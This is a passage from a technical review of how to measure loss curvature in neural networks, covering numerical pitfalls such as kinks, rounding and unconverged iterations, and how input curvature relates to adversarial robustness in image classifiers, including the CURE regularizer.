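Because the logits of a ReLU network have no curvature of their own except at kinks, where a unit switches on or off, a finite difference of their gradients depends on whether the step crosses a kink. Suppose that along some direction the gradient is constant except for a jump of 1 at a distance of 0.01. The estimate then varies with the step size $h$:

| Step size $h$ | Change in gradient | Estimated curvature |
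|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.011 | 1 | 91 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

All five estimates are calculated correctly, but they keep changing as $h$ shrinks. They climb towards 100, then drop to 0 once the step no longer reaches the kink.

A step in the opposite direction gives 0 for every $h$ in the table if there is no kink on that side of the starting point. For a true matrix, reversing $v$ would reverse $Hv$. Power iteration and Lanczos both require multiplication by a fixed matrix, so when a step crosses only one or two kinks, the "eigenvalues" they return may not belong to any matrix.

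The estimate is more stable when the step crosses many small kinks. If the gradient rises by 0.01 at kinks spaced 0.001 apart, a step of 0.1 gives an estimate of about 10 in either direction, while a step of 0.0005 gives either 0 or 20. It is therefore sensible to repeat the measurement for several step sizes $h$ and look for a range where the result barely changes.

Another remedy is to replace ReLU with a smooth function, as Srinivas and colleagues did, but the curvature estimate then depends on how smooth the function is. A common choice is $\ln(1+e^{\beta x})/\beta$, whose second derivative at zero, where ReLU has its kink, is $\beta/4$. This is 2.5 for $\beta = 10$ and 250 for $\beta = 1000$, although the two functions never differ by more than 0.07.

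Since an exact Hessian-vector product leaves out the kinks, it can disagree with a finite difference even when the arithmetic is perfect.

### Rounding against truncation

Computers store each number with limited precision. The *unit roundoff* $u$ is the largest relative error that rounding to a given format can cause. It is $2^{-24}$ (about $6 \times 10^{-8}$) for float32, the standard 32-bit format, and $2^{-8}$ (about 0.004) for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training large networks.

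Let $g$ be the gradient of a smooth loss that depends on one variable. A Taylor expansion gives

$$\frac{g(x+h)-g(x)}{h} = g'(x) + \frac{h}{2}\,g''(x) + \dots$$

where $g'$ is the curvature and $g''$ is the third derivative of the loss. If $g''$ is about 1, cutting off the series causes an error of about $h/2$, the *truncation error*. If the gradients are also about 1, rounding can shift each of them by $u$ and their difference by $2u$, which becomes $2u/h$ after the division. The total error is about

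$$E(h) = \frac{h}{2} + \frac{2u}{h}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $h = 2\sqrt{u}$, where both terms equal $\sqrt{u}$, so the smallest error is $2\sqrt{u}$. In float32, the best step and the resulting error are both about 0.0005. In bfloat16, both are about 0.12, so a true curvature of 1 could be estimated as 0.88 or 1.12 even with the best step. A step of 0.001 would be useless in bfloat16, because adding 0.001 to a pixel value of 0.75 gives 0.75 again after rounding.

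Real gradients have more rounding error than $u$, because the computer rounds repeatedly during the long chain of sums and products that produces them. If the error in each gradient is $100u$ instead of $u$, the smallest achievable error in the curvature estimate is ten times as large, or about 0.005 in float32.

*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) uses *central differences*, which compare the gradients at $x+h$ and $x-h$. This cancels the $h/2$ term, and with derivatives of order 1 the error is about $h^2/6 + u/h$. The smallest error is about 0.000016 in float32, at a step of 0.006, and 0.026 in bfloat16, at a step of 0.23. Granziol and Juarev give errors of similar magnitude for language models, about 0.00001 in float32 and 0.01 in bfloat16. Each product takes two new gradients instead of one. Central differences do not solve the problem of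 kinks. For the single kink above, they give a curvature estimate of 25 at $h = 0.02$.

Some programs estimate second derivatives from values of the loss instead of gradients. This divides the rounding error by $h^2$, where $h$ is the step size. In float32, if the loss is about 1 and $h = 0.001$, this can add an error of 0.24 to the estimate. *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)* (2025) calls this approach simple but not robust, and reports that the result was sensitive to the step size in experiments.

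Exact Hessian-vector products need no finite-difference step, but rounding still limits how accurately the eigenvalues can be computed. *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even a good routine computes each eigenvalue with an error of about $u$ times the largest one. For the standard CIFAR-100 network above, whose Hessian norm was 6,062, this error is about 0.0004 in float32. It hardly affects the top eigenvalue, but a count of "flat" directions with eigenvalues below 0.0004 would mostly reflect rounding error.

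Small eigenvalues matter most in calculations that invert the Hessian, such as the influence function, which estimates how removing a training example would change a network. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) notes that most eigenvalues lie close to zero, which makes the inverse unstable. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to every eigenvalue. In the paper's ResNet experiments, this constant was about 0.0001, while the most negative eigenvalue was about −5.

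### Iterations that have not converged

A fixed number of power iterations can stop far from the answer when two eigenvalues have nearly the same magnitude. Suppose the eigenvalues are 10 and −9.5 and the starting vector has equal components along both eigenvectors. After $k$ multiplications the estimate is

$$\frac{10 - 9.5\,r}{1+r}, \qquad r = 0.95^{2k}$$

| Multiplications | Estimate |
|---|---|
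| 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 7.8 |
| 50 | 9.9 |

A researcher who always runs 20 steps would report a curvature 22% too low. If the second eigenvalue were +9.5, the estimate after 20 steps would be 9.94, which is close enough for most purposes, though the vector would still be about 20 degrees from the true eigenvector. Eigenvalues of similar magnitude therefore distort the estimate most when they have opposite signs.

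A large *residual*, the length of $Hv - \lambda v$ for the current estimate $\lambda$ and unit vector $v$, shows that the estimate has not converged. Computing the residual requires no further products with $H$. Because $H$ is symmetric, at least one of its eigenvalues lies within the residual of $\lambda$. In the example, the residual after 20 steps is 6.2, so the estimate of 7.8 is clearly not final.

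Shifting the eigenvalues speeds up convergence. *On the Second-order Convergence Properties of Random Search Methods* (2021) applies the power method to $I - \eta H$, where $\eta$ is at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue magnitude of $H$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the eigenvalues 10 and −9.5 become 0 and 1.95, so a single multiplication isolates the negative one. Adding 9.5 to every eigenvalue of $H$ isolates the positive one in the same way.

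How often negative eigenvalues cause problems depends on the loss and the data. For the weight Hessian of the training loss, *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape* (2022) found that the largest positive eigenvalues always exceeded the negative ones in magnitude, and *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* (2024) reports that power iteration rarely returned a negative eigenvalue. Large negative eigenvalues may be more common on data that a network was not trained on. *HessFormer* (2025) found them in the Pythia language models on an unfamiliar dataset, where they remained as the sample grew, whereas the negative eigenvalues on Pythia's own training data disappeared.

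Lanczos finds the pair 10 and −9.5 exactly in two steps, but it too can be slow when eigenvalues are close together. *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2021) used 40 steps for image networks and 45 for language networks, and checked that the top eigenvalue had stopped changing. The one exception was a ResNet that applied ReLU before batch normalization, which needed 200 steps because its top eigenvalue was so close to the others.

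Rounding also causes a problem specific to the Lanczos algorithm. Its vectors are orthogonal in exact arithmetic, but with rounding they gradually stop being orthogonal, and the algorithm finds the same eigenvalue again. A count of large eigenvalues would include these "ghost" copies. Gilmer and colleagues stored the vectors in 64-bit precision and made each new vector orthogonal to all earlier ones, which takes more memory.

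Running Lanczos for $m$ steps returns values spread over the whole spectrum. *Deep Curvature Suite* (2019) corrects the misconception that these are the top $m$ eigenvalues. In one test on a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix, 30 steps reproduced the overall shape of the spectrum, including the most negative eigenvalue, which would be impossible if all 30 values came from the top.

### Noise from random vectors

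The error of Hutchinson's trace estimator comes only from the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian. For one vector $v$ of random signs, it is

$$v^\top H v - \operatorname{tr}(H) = 2\sum_{i<j} H_{ij}\,v_iv_j$$

The products $v_iv_j$ are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so the variance of an average over $n$ vectors is

$$\frac{4}{n}\sum_{i<j}H_{ij}^2 = \frac{2}{n}\Big(\|H\|_F^2 - \sum_i H_{ii}^2\Big)$$

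For the two-pixel Hessian, with 4s on the diagonal and 3s off it, the estimate from one vector has a variance of 36 and a standard deviation of 6. The two possible results, 14 and 2, are each 6 away from the true trace of 8. With ten vectors the standard deviation is still 1.9, or 24% of the trace. Gaussian vectors give noisier estimates because their squared entries vary too. With $n$ Gaussian vectors the variance is $2\|H\|_F^2/n$, so the standard deviation for a single vector is 10.

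The same formula applies to the squared Frobenius norm, with $H^2$ in place of $H$. Input Hessians tend to have only a few large eigenvalues. When one eigenvalue dominates and its eigenvector is spread over many pixels, the relative standard deviation with $n$ vectors is about $\sqrt{2/n}$, which is 45% for ten vectors and 14% for a hundred. Reducing it to 1% would take about 20,000 vectors, whereas 3,072 Hessian-vector products are enough to compute the whole input Hessian of a CIFAR-10 image exactly.

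Averaging over images reduces this noise. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tracked the Frobenius norm during training using 100 vectors per image and averaged over 1,000 images, so the noise had little effect on their curves. A ranking of individual images is more sensitive to the noise. Garg and colleagues used only ten vectors per image but averaged over up to 300 passes through the training data, and found that more vectors improved the results only slightly. When comparing two networks, using the same random vectors for both also cancels part of the noise.

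Computing the top eigenvalue, trace and Frobenius norm of a ReLU classifier's exact input Hessian does not require random vectors. The Hessian is $J^\top AJ$, and with ten classes the Jacobian $J$ takes ten backward passes. The 10 by 10 matrix $AJJ^\top$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the full 3,072 by 3,072 Hessian, so those ten passes are enough to compute all three quantities without random noise or error from unfinished iterations. *Training on the Edge of Stability Is Caused by Layerwise Jacobian Alignment* uses the same fact about matrix products to replace a large matrix with a small one.

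### Batches, batch normalization and the choice of images

Researchers often measure sharpness on small batches. Pouplin, Roy and colleagues note in *On the Curvature of the Loss Landscape* (2023) that the full Hessian is the average of the Hessians of equal-sized batches. The batch traces therefore average exactly to the full trace.

An average of the batches' top eigenvalues can be too high but never too low. Let $u_1$ be the top eigenvector of the full Hessian $H$. With $H_b$ as the Hessian of batch $b$ and $B$ as the number of batches,

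$$\lambda_{\max}(H) = u_1^\top H u_1 = \frac1B\sum_b u_1^\top H_b u_1 \le \frac1B\sum_b \lambda_{\max}(H_b)$$

because $u_1$ need not be the steepest direction for any single batch. Suppose one batch has eigenvalue 4 along the first weight and 0 along the second, and another batch has the reverse. Each has a top eigenvalue of 4, but the average Hessian has both eigenvalues equal to 2. The batch average would be twice the true sharpness.

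The size of this bias varies. *HessFormer* reports that all eigenvalues of the language models shrank as the sample grew. *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks* (2019) used 5% of a training set of 50,000 small images and found the leading eigenvalues close enough to those of the full set for its analysis. It kept the same 5% throughout because an eigenvalue routine assumes that the matrix stays the same between matrix-vector products, and using a fresh batch for each product would change it. *Neumann Optimizer* (2017) points out that Lanczos on one batch gives good information about the eigenvalues of that batch. These may differ from the eigenvalues of the full data, which one can test by doubling the sample.

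Batch normalization further complicates curvature estimates because it works differently in training and evaluation modes. In training mode, it subtracts the current batch's mean from each signal and divides by the batch's standard deviation. In evaluation mode, it uses fixed averages stored during training. For example, if a batch contains two images whose signals are 3 and 7, training mode turns them into −1 and 1, as it would 3 and 8. A small change to either image therefore doesn't affect the output in training mode, so the gradient and curvature through this layer are zero. In evaluation mode, a stored mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 would leave the signals unchanged.

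In training mode, the loss on one image also depends on the other images in the batch. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* therefore defines the loss per batch instead of per image, which makes the batch size part of the definition. Evaluation mode is the natural choice for studying robustness because deployed networks run in that mode.

Curvature estimates also depend on which images are used. Srinivas and colleagues found a more than tenfold gap between training and test images, and curvature on the two sets can move in opposite directions during training. When Garg and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the average curvature on training images rose until the network began to overfit, at about the 20th pass through the data, and then fell. On held-out images, it kept rising.

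### Probabilities that round to 1

For two classes whose logits differ by $m$ in favour of the correct one, the probability of the correct class is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

and the second derivative of the loss with respect to $m$ is $p(1-p)$. The next float32 number above 1 is $1 + 2^{-23}$. If $e^{-m}$ is below half that gap, $2^{-24}$, the computer rounds $1+e^{-m}$ to exactly 1. This happens once $m$ exceeds $24 \ln 2$, or about 16.6. The computed $p$ is then exactly 1, and any formula that uses $p(1-p)$ gives a curvature of zero.

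The error is already large just below that limit. At $m = 16.5$, the true value of $1-p$ is about $6.8 \times 10^{-8}$, but the computed value is $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$, which is 75% too large. In bfloat16 the limit is only $8 \ln 2$, or about 5.5, where the true probability is 99.6%, a common level of confidence for an image classifier.

The true curvature $p(1-p)$ at $m = 17$ is $4 \times 10^{-8}$, so small that rounding it to zero hardly changes an average over many images. The rounding does affect rankings, because every image with a margin above 16.6 ties at zero. It has an even larger effect on normalized curvature, the Hessian norm divided by the gradient norm. If the gradient of $m$ with respect to the image has length $a$ and $m$ is locally linear, the gradient of the loss has length $(1-p)a$ and the Hessian has norm $p(1-p)a^2$. The computed ratio is zero, whereas the true ratio,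 ignoring the small constant in the denominator, is $pa$, or almost $a$ for a confident prediction.

Computing $1-p$ directly as $e^{-m}/(1+e^{-m})$, instead of subtracting $p$ from 1, avoids the rounding error up to a margin of about 87, because float32 can represent numbers as small as about $10^{-38}$. Keeping the original formula but using 64-bit numbers raises the limit from 16.6 to about 36.7. With either change, curvature would still decline as confidence rises, as it would in exact arithmetic. Rounding $p$ to 1 can also make the gradient vanish, which can cause an attack to fail.

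### Choosing a finite step on purpose

A finite step introduces error into a curvature estimate, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use one deliberately because an attacker also moves the image a finite distance. Their argument is especially strong for ReLU networks, where the curvature at a single point does not reflect any nearby kinks in the loss.

A finite difference can be read as an average of the curvature over the step. The change in the gradient divided by $h$ equals the average Hessian-vector product along the step. Granziol and Juarev prove a similar result for the second difference of the loss, $\big(L(x+h) - 2L(x) + L(x-h)\big)/h^2$. It is a weighted average of the curvature between $x-h$ and $x+h$, where the weight is greatest at $x$ and falls linearly to zero at both ends.

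Averaging can remove ripples that have little effect on the loss. Consider the function $\tfrac12x^2 + 0.0001\sin(1000x)$, a one-dimensional version of an example from Granziol and Juarev. The ripple changes the function's value by at most 0.0001, but it makes the pointwise curvature vary between −99 and 101. With $h = 0.1$, the second difference stays between 0.96 and 1.04, close to the underlying parabola's curvature of 1.

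The curvature at the current point is sometimes a better choice than the average. Granziol and Juarev ran an optimizer on a rippled surface of this kind, setting its step size and momentum from the curvature. It converged only when they used the curvature at the current point.

The main objection to a finite step is that the curvature estimate then depends on the step size. The estimate for a loss with a constant curvature of 10 is 10 at every step size, but the estimate for the loss with the single kink above is 0 at $h = 0.001$, 50 at $h = 0.02$, and 1 at $h = 1$. The kinked loss therefore looks flatter than the other at the smallest and largest of these steps, and more curved at the middle one.

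Matching $h$ to the size of the perturbation resolves the ambiguity. At a distance of 0.02, the kink adds 0.01 to the loss and the constant curvature adds 0.002. At a distance of 1, the kink adds 0.99 and the constant curvature adds 5. In both cases the estimate with the matching $h$ ranks the two correctly. However, a researcher who steps that far could simply measure the increase in the loss, which is closer to what an attacker cares about.

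Published step sizes are hard to compare because their effect depends on the pixel scale. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used $h = 1.5$ in their curvature penalty for CIFAR-10, with directions of length 1 and pixel values from 0 to 255. This step changes each pixel value by 0.027 of a brightness level. An attack that changes every value by 8 levels moves the image a distance of 443, about 300 times as far. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the same attack would move the image a distance of 1.74, and a step of 1.5 would cover most of it. They do not report the $h$ used for their curvature profiles.

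Garg and colleagues used a step about nine times as long as that of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, even though their $h = 0.001$ is 1,500 times smaller. The difference arises because their pixels run from 0 to 1 and their direction vectors have entries of ±1, which gives each vector a length of 55. They chose 0.001 from a range between 0.0001 and 0.01 because it gave the best match with an independent measure of memorization. This is reasonable for detecting memorized images, but it does not make 0.001 the right value for measuring robustness.

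The most extensive comparison of pointwise and finite-scale curvature concerns the weights. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with many settings and kept those with a training loss of at most 0.01, leaving 24 to 58 networks per group. They measured pointwise sharpness with the trace and top eigenvalue of the weight Hessian, after scaling each direction by the size of its weight. For the finite-scale versions, they changed the weights and recorded how much the loss rose. In the trace version, they changed each weight at random, with a standard deviation of half that weight's size.

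They then asked how often the flatter of two networks had the larger *generalization gap*, the difference between test loss and training loss. This should be rare if flatness predicts good generalization, and should happen about 50% of the time if the two are unrelated.

| Network | Trace, at a point | Trace, finite scale | Top eigenvalue, at a point | Top eigenvalue, finite scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
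| ResNet-18 | 55.4% | 13.3% | 57.2% | 26.9% |
| VGG13 | 63.3% | 21.2% | 63.6% | 32.8% |
| ResNet-18, no batch normalization | 63.4% | 19.1% | 59.5% | 30.2% |
| VGG13, no batch normalization | 56.8% | 17.5% | 55.6% | 27.8% |
| WideResNet | 46.0% | 5.8% | 42.0% | 12.3% |
| Vision transformer | 84.8% | 26.6% | 77.3% | 55.3% |
| WideResNet, no batch normalization | 58.1% | 46.3% | 59.5% | 49.1% |
| Vision transformer, no layer normalization | 39.4% | 32.0% | 39.4% | 26.5% |

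The first four groups used CIFAR-10 and the others CIFAR-100. Sharpness measured at a point usually did worse than chance. Measured at a finite scale, it did better in every row, though it stayed close to chance for the WideResNet without batch normalization. The choice of scale mattered more than the choice between trace and top eigenvalue.

The advantage was less consistent when Cheng and colleagues combined sharpness with a measure of network complexity and counted contradictions only among pairs in which one network was both flatter and simpler. When they measured complexity by the overall size of the weights, using the finite scale cut the contradiction rate from 49.5% to 3.4% for ResNet-18 without batch normalization, but raised it from 24.5% to 39.5% for the vision transformer without layer normalization.

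These results show that whether a curvature measure is informative can depend on scale, but they concern changes to the weights and accuracy on ordinary test images. None of the works discussed here makes a comparison of this size for input curvature and adversarial attacks. Changing a weight by half its size is also a large perturbation, so the finite-scale measure is closer to a test of noise tolerance than to a second derivative. The constants differ too. As the perturbation shrinks, the finite-scale trace of Cheng and colleagues approaches half the ordinary trace, while their finite-scale top eigenvalue approaches the ordinary one.

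### What a reported curvature value should state

To reproduce a curvature value, a reader needs to know:

- **The function and its units.** This means the loss, the label used, whether the derivatives are with respect to the image or the weights, and the scale of the pixels. Many programs divide CIFAR-10 pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.25 before the first layer. Differentiating after that division makes every eigenvalue about 16 times smaller.
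- **The summary.** A top eigenvalue may be the largest or the largest in magnitude, and a Frobenius norm may be squared. Garg and colleagues leave out the factor $1/h^2$ because they need only relative values, so their numbers are not comparable with those of studies that keep it.
- **The derivative.** For a finite difference, this includes the type of difference, the length of the step in a named norm and the choice of direction, preferably with results for several steps. For an exact product, it includes the activation function.
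- **The precision of the calculation.** The number format, the number of iterations and the final residual belong here, or the number of random vectors and the standard error.
- **The data and the state of the network.** These are the number of images, whether they come from the training or test set, whether misclassified images count, the batch size, the mode of batch normalization and the point in training.

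A complete description of a curvature measurement can still be short, for example: "We computed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss for the correct label, with respect to pixels scaled from 0 to 1, and averaged it over the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, including misclassified ones. We used a ReLU network after its last training epoch, with batch normalization in evaluation mode. We computed the exact Jacobian in 64-bit precision, using ten backward passes per image."

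## What curvature with respect to the input says about robustness

Low input curvature protects a network only to the extent that it forces an attacker to move an image further. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate how far the attacker must move the image by replacing the loss near it with a quadratic function. They test this by training a network to have low curvature and then attacking it.

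### The smallest perturbation under a quadratic model

Take a classifier with two classes and an image $x$ that it classifies correctly. The prediction changes when the probability of the correct class falls to one half, where the cross-entropy loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The *slack* $c = \ln 2 - L(x)$ is the amount by which the loss has to rise. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss, $H$ its input Hessian, $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of $H$, which the derivation assumes is positive, and $u$ the matching eigenvector of length 1. In the quadratic model, a perturbation $r$ changes the prediction if

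$$g^\top r + \tfrac12 r^\top H r \ge c$$

Let $r^*$ be the shortest perturbation that satisfies this, with $\ell_2$ length $\alpha$. The first term is at most $\|g\|\alpha$, which it reaches when $r^*$ points along the gradient. The second is at most $\nu\alpha^2/2$, which it reaches when $r^*$ points along $u$. Therefore $\|g\|\alpha + \nu\alpha^2/2 \ge c$, and solving for $\alpha$ gives a lower bound:

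$$\|r^*\| \ge \frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right)$$

For an upper bound, one perturbation that works is enough. A step along $u$ or $-u$, whichever goes uphill, changes the prediction once $|g^\top u|\alpha + \nu\alpha^2/2$ reaches $c$. This gives the same formula with $|g^\top u|$ in place of $\|g\|$:

$$\|r^*\| \le \frac{|g^\top u|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{(g^\top u)^2}}-1\right)$$

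With a gradient norm of 1, a slack of 1 and $|g^\top u| = 0.5$, the bounds are:

| Curvature $\nu$ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

A slack of 1 is only an illustration, since the slack of a two-class cross-entropy loss is at most 0.69. The two bounds are equal when the gradient is parallel to $u$, because $|g^\top u|$ then equals $\|g\|$. They also converge as curvature grows, since both tend towards $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$.

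Every row of the table has the same gradient norm and slack, so higher curvature can only make the image easier to attack. Real networks differ in all three quantities at once, so an image with lower curvature can be easier to attack. Suppose the gradient is parallel to $u$ and the slack is 1. The smallest perturbation is then 0.32 for an image with curvature 1 and gradient norm 3, and 0.36 for an image with curvature 10 and gradient norm 1.

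The bounds are derived from the quadratic model, and the real loss can differ from it, especially where the network is very confident. With more than two classes, the upper bound can also fail because a loss above $\ln 2$ no longer implies a wrong prediction. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 and two others 0.3 each has a loss above $\ln 2$ and is still right. The lower bound still holds under the quadratic model, because the correct class is the most probable whenever its probability is above one half. However, it is much smaller in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. A perturbation that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by $\varepsilon$ has an $\ell_2$ size of about $55\varepsilon$, so an $\ell_2$ bound of 0.73 gives an $\ell_\infty$ bound of only about 0.013.

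### Curvature before and after adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested how adversarial training changes curvature by fine-tuning an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on adversarial examples for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. They generated the examples with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest point at which the prediction changes. Starting from a trained network separates the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of training from scratch. They computed curvature profiles at 100 random test images from CIFAR-10, and did the same for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. On both datasets, the large eigenvalues were far smaller after fine-tuning.

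The network also became much more robust. On CIFAR-10, at an $\ell_\infty$ size of 4/255, accuracy rose from 0.2% to 56.9% under 20-step PGD and from 38.0% to 61.0% under the one-step fast gradient sign method. The original network was therefore almost 38 points less accurate under the 20-step attack than under the one-step attack, while the fine-tuned network was only about four points less accurate. Low curvature explains the smaller gap, because where the loss is almost linear, the gradient hardly changes along the way and a single step is nearly as effective as 20.

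They also measured how closely the gradient lines up with the direction of greatest curvature. Averaged over 1,000 test images, the cosine of the angle between the two was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, while two random directions would give about 0.02. They conclude that the bounds are approximately tight in practice. If curvature, slack and gradient norm all equal 1, the upper bound is 43% above the lower one at a cosine of 0.43 and 6% above it at 0.90. So "approximately tight" fits the fine-tuned network but somewhat overstates how tight the bounds are for the original.

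Some of this alignment comes from the loss function. In a two-class ReLU network away from any kink, the loss depends on the image only through the true margin. If $a$ is the gradient of that margin, the gradient of the loss is $-(1-p)a$ and its Hessian is $p(1-p)aa^\top$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. The gradient and the top eigenvector are therefore parallel, whatever the network has learned. With ten classes, the two directions can differ because the loss depends on the margins over several rival classes.

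Such profiles show that curvature fell while robustness rose. But adversarial training changes the weights in every layer, so some other change could have made the network more robust and lowered curvature as a side effect.

### Penalizing curvature directly

To settle the question, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lowered the curvature without using any adversarial examples. Their method, CURE (short for curvature regularization), adds a penalty to the loss. For each training image, it works as follows:

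1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the image $x$.
2. Take the sign of every entry of the gradient and scale the result to length 1. Call this direction $z$.
3. Move the image a distance $h$ along $z$ and compute the gradient again.
4. Adjust the weights to lower

$$L(x) + \gamma\,\big\|\nabla L(x+hz) - \nabla L(x)\big\|^2$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Penalizing all the eigenvalues equally would require many random directions per image. One direction is enough in practice because only a few eigenvalues are large and the gradient tends to point towards their eigenvectors. Using the gradient itself instead of its signs gave almost identical results.

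Training started from an ordinary network and lasted 20 epochs. The step $h$ grew from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs. The value of $\gamma$ was 4 for the ResNet-18 and 8 for a larger WideResNet. The CIFAR-10 results below are for 20-step PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation size of 8/255.

| Network and accuracy | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
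| ResNet-18, robust | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| WideResNet, robust | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

On SVHN, at a size of 12/255, CURE raised robust accuracy from 0.9% to 28.4%, against a published figure of 33% for adversarial training.

Unlike the profiles, this experiment gives evidence on whether low curvature causes robustness, because it intervenes on curvature directly. CURE achieved more than four fifths of the robust accuracy of adversarial training on the ResNet-18. If low curvature were only a by-product of adversarial training, producing it by other means should have left the network as fragile as before. During fine-tuning, the Frobenius norm of the Hessian fell as robust accuracy rose, even though the penalty acts on a single direction per image. The choice of direction does not explain the result, because earlier work had found that training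 on one-step attacks, which move the image in the same direction as $z$, does not make a network robust.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap between CURE and adversarial training may come from higher-order effects that a quadratic model leaves out and from poorly tuned values of $\gamma$ and $h$. They also say CURE takes less computation, because it needs two backward passes where a strong attack needs about ten. This advantage depends on the number of attack steps. Srinivas and colleagues timed both methods at about 500 seconds per epoch when adversarial training used only three steps.

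### Whether CURE hides adversarial examples

A penalty on the gradient's behaviour may cause gradient masking, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested for it on the WideResNet in two ways. They first gave PGD more steps. Accuracy was 41.1% after both 40 and 100 steps, barely below the 41.4% after 20. They then used SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes from the loss at random nearby points instead of using the network's gradient. If the gradients were misleading, SPSA should have found many adversarial examples that PGD missed, but it did worse overall, leaving an accuracy of 44.5%. On 1,000 images, the two attacks reached similar true margins, with a few exceptions.

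These checks make severe masking unlikely, but the 41.4% may still be a smaller overestimate. When AutoAttack was introduced, after CURE, it lowered almost all the published robustness figures it was tested on, so the 41.4% is best read as an upper limit on the network's robustness. It is also far below the 75.28% that Bunzel lists under AutoAttack for the most robust CIFAR-10 model at the same perturbation size. CURE remains of interest as an experiment on why networks are robust, which is also its main role in the original paper.

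Xue, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization*, later tested a related penalty against AutoAttack in dataset distillation, which compresses a training set into a few synthetic images per class. They penalized input curvature on the real images during distillation, then trained a ResNet-18 on the synthetic ones. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with ten synthetic images per class, accuracy under AutoAttack was 19.7%, compared with 5.0% without the penalty. Distilling with an adversarially trained network instead of using the penalty gave 10.0%, no better than guessing.

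The penalty also raised clean accuracy from 42.4% to 57.9%, so some of the gain may come from more informative synthetic images. To derive their method, Xue and colleagues drop the gradient from their bound on the adversarial loss, arguing that it contributes little when the loss is convex and the synthetic data are good. But a deep network's loss is generally not convex in its input, and other experiments suggest that the gradient matters a lot.

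### Separating curvature from steepness

Srinivas and colleagues trained networks that differ in steepness as well as curvature, including one with CURE, and attacked them with PGD in the $\ell_2$ norm. All are versions of a ResNet-18 with 76% to 77% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. The norms are averages over test images.

| Training | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Accuracy at size 0.1 | Accuracy at size 0.2 |
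|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature architecture | 22.0 | 1,144 | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Low-curvature architecture and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 64.7% | 45.0% |

The low-curvature architecture cut the Hessian norm by 81% but slightly increased the gradient norm, and accuracy against perturbations of size 0.1 rose by only about two points. The gradient penalty reduced both norms and raised that accuracy by more than 23 points. CURE had the same gradient norm as the gradient penalty and almost the same robust accuracy.

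This considerably weakens the causal argument from CURE. The penalty was meant to change curvature, but it also more than halved the steepness of the loss, and a plain gradient penalty did equally well. As far as this comparison can isolate the effect of low curvature, it achieved little by itself.

Low curvature was more useful once the gradient was small. Adding the low-curvature architecture to the gradient penalty gained 2.3 points at perturbation size 0.1 and 4.6 at 0.2. The quadratic model predicts this growth, because the gradient's contribution to the loss is proportional to the distance moved and the curvature's contribution is proportional to the distance squared. Both sizes are well below the 0.5 common in $\ell_2$ tests on CIFAR-10, so curvature might matter more at that size.

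Their theory uses the normalized curvature $C(x)$. To second order, a perturbation of length $\rho$ changes the loss by at most about

$$\rho\,\|\nabla L(x)\|\,\big(1 + \rho\, C(x)\big)$$

In the formula, the gradient norm multiplies the whole expression, and curvature determines how quickly a linear approximation to the loss becomes inaccurate. Srinivas and colleagues conclude that low curvature is necessary for robustness, but an inequality of this kind proves only that a small gradient together with low curvature is sufficient. A network could have high curvature in directions that bend the loss downwards without being any less robust.

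The averages in the table also allow a rough check of the lower bound derived above. With a slack of 0.5, the bound is 0.010 for the standard network, 0.016 for the low-curvature architecture, 0.024 for CURE and 0.031 for adversarial training. These values rank the four networks correctly by robustness but are far too small. The standard network still classified 37.6% of the test images correctly at a distance of 0.1, ten times its bound. Computing the bound from averages does not give the average of the bounds for individual images, and a minority of images with extreme curvature may account for much of the mean Hessian norm. These averages are therefore of little use for predicting how large a perturbation a typical image can withstand.

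### Curvature of the margin and certificates

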